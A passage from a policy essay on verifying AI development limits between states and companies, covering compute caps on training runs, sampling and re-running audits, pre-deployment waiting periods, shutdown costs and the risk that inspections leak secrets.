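For undeclared runs, the level of the cap matters more. By Shavit's figures, 100,000 H100s can do about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations a year at full speed. A run of 10²⁶ operations would use 3.2% of that, and a run of 10²⁵ would use 0.32%. The verifier would have to account for almost 97% of the chip time to rule out a 10²⁶ run, and 99.7% to rule out a 10²⁵ run. The tightest energy limit that Kimpson and colleagues calculated for an A100 left 5.9% of capacity unexplained. In a data centre of this size, that would be enough for almost two 10²⁶ runs a year, or almost nineteen 10²⁵ runs.

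Re-running samples is more precise if the operator has covered the hidden run with false records. When the verifier samples in proportion to chip time, about 93 re-runs give a 95% chance of catching the larger run, and about 940 give the same chance for the smaller. Both numbers are manageable, but re-runs would miss a run left out of the records, so the verifier would also have to account for any unrecorded chip time. A treaty with a cap of 10²⁵ would need much better accounting than anyone has shown, while a cap of 10²⁶ looks difficult but more feasible to verify.

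### A pause between models

A waiting period has to start on a definite date, but training may not have a definite end. Erben and colleagues expect some developers to move towards updating their models continuously. A company could then keep making small updates to a nearly finished model, say that training was still in progress, and use last week's saved version for research. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover every saved version above some level of capability. The operator could commit to the weights each time it saved them, which would give each version a date that nobody could change later. Somebody would still have to test which versions were significantly more capable than the previous model.

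During the wait, the rule would simply be that the new model stays switched off. The verifier could check this by re-running random samples of the recorded work on the older model that the operator claims to be using. If 1% of the records concealed use of the new model, about 300 samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Engineers are already trying to make a similar claim checkable, that the model doing a company's internal research has passed certain tests.

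The exemption for safety and security work makes this much harder, because the verifier would expect to find the new model running and would have to decide whether each job was exempt. An AI agent that finds a bug in a training program may be making the next model safer, more capable or both. Embedded evaluators could ask the engineers and read the results, which is probably good enough for a domestic law, but the United States and China seem very unlikely to give each other's evaluators the same access. It might help to narrow the exemption so that the new model could run only on a few listed pods during the wait. The verifier would then have to judge the purpose of the work only on those pods, and could treat any use elsewhere as a violation.

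The benefit of this checking may be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers kept working with the best AI already in use, which was only slightly behind. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might add a year or two. The estimated delays come from a single model of a process that nobody has observed from start to finish. Still, the chance to avoid a four-month delay would tempt a company to cheat, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei (quoted by Lotz).

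### Who should move first?

Engineers can't finish designing these tools until they know which claims to check. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo asks companies and governments which claims matter most, because some tools can check several rules but others only one. Its three examples of claims are that certain chips are doing only inference, that they are running a particular tested model, and that training is using the agreed code and data.

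The size of training run that a rule bans could settle much of the verification design. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 accelerators, the example in Lucid Computing's traffic-cap design, would need about 11 years to do 10²⁶ operations of training, so a ban on runs of that size could rely heavily on a traffic cap around each rack. The same rack could do 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, in about 13 months, so a ban at that level would also need memory wipes or some other check inside the rack. Engineers would also have to know how quickly the verifier must detect a violation. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, a power meter sometimes failed to catch a well-disguised run within a day. That might be acceptable for a rule about runs that last months, but only if the parties also agreed how many false alarms they could tolerate.

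Negotiators face the reverse problem, since a precise limit is worth little to a government that cannot tell whether its rival is keeping to it. This may be one reason the July letter asked for tools before limits. The difficulty of checking does not explain all the vagueness, though. The EU had no means of measuring training directly, but it wrote an exact threshold into law because it can fine companies that lie. For domestic rules in the US, politics may matter more than measurement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the strictest state bills had failed by June 2026, while laws close to existing industry practice had passed.

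In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, before they had the means to check the limit properly. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after each side had measured an explosion at the other's test site in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment and they had negotiated stricter checks. Amodo cites that experiment as a model for AI. The agreed limit gave scientists something definite to measure, but AI changes far too fast to wait sixteen years. Provisional limits, detection times and error rates, which governments could revise later, would let engineers start without waiting for a treaty.

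Scher and Thiergart think good verification could encourage governments to reach agreements, as it has in the past. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also suggests that trusted and confidential ways of checking claims could help prevent an arms race. Cankaya, who designs such tools, thinks, however, that governments currently favour faster AI development and that the mere possibility of verification is unlikely to change their minds. Amodei's position supports this view. Amodei wants AI companies to slow down, but in the November essay calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A verifier could ease that fear by showing that China had stopped too, but this would not persuade someone who thinks the benefits of AI are too great to give up.

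Lack of political will is probably the bigger obstacle today, but that is a weak reason to delay the tools, because opinion can change faster than tools can be developed. Four months separated the employees' letter from Amodei's outline of a law, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to need about three years for a proof of concept of their training proofs. Cankaya argues that research done in advance could be decisive if leaders suddenly became convinced of an extreme risk. Some of that work is under way. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing has fitted measuring equipment to racks of H100s, and a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

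### Cruder measures, secrecy and cost

Governments could also act before the tools are ready. Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often replace technology, so inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. This would show where the chips are, but not what they are computing.

Switching the chips off would also answer that question. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 100 megawatts, and a forbidden run on 4,000 of them adds or replaces about 4 megawatts, which is hard to detect within the normal load. If the chips are supposed to be off, a 4-megawatt draw is obvious on any meter. This makes a shutdown the easiest rule to check at a declared site, which is the strongest argument against the claim that governments can do nothing until the tools exist. But a shutdown doesn't address hidden sites,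 and it stops permitted work as well as forbidden work.

A shutdown is also expensive. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion. If they last five years, shutting them down for a year wastes $600 million, before counting customers' losses. Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's internal links would cost 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's price, or $6–45 million if only the chips are counted. Even at several times that price, the taps would pay for themselves within months if they avoided a shutdown. A crude measure could therefore serve for a short emergency, but governments would face heavy pressure to end it, and without better tools they would have nothing to replace it with.

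The risk of leaking secrets is a more serious objection than cost. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If an inspection leaked the weights of the best American model, that lead could disappear in a day, and a company might reasonably fear this more than a rival's cheating. Amodo wants the parties to agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, while weights, training data, customer data and test questions stay private. This is realistic for a rule about which model is running, but would work poorly for a rule about the purpose of research, because an auditor would have to learn what the company is working on.

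Less advanced tools generally make inspections more intrusive, because inspectors have to look at details that a device could have reduced to a pass or a fail. Countries can avoid asking for access by using satellites, energy records and intelligence, but Erben and colleagues consider such unilateral monitoring intrusive too, and would keep it as a last resort against developers suspected of persistent fraud. A country's courts can limit what inspectors may look at and punish them for leaks, but there is no such court between rival states. Each government would therefore have to decide how much of its own industry it was willing to expose in order to inspect the other's.
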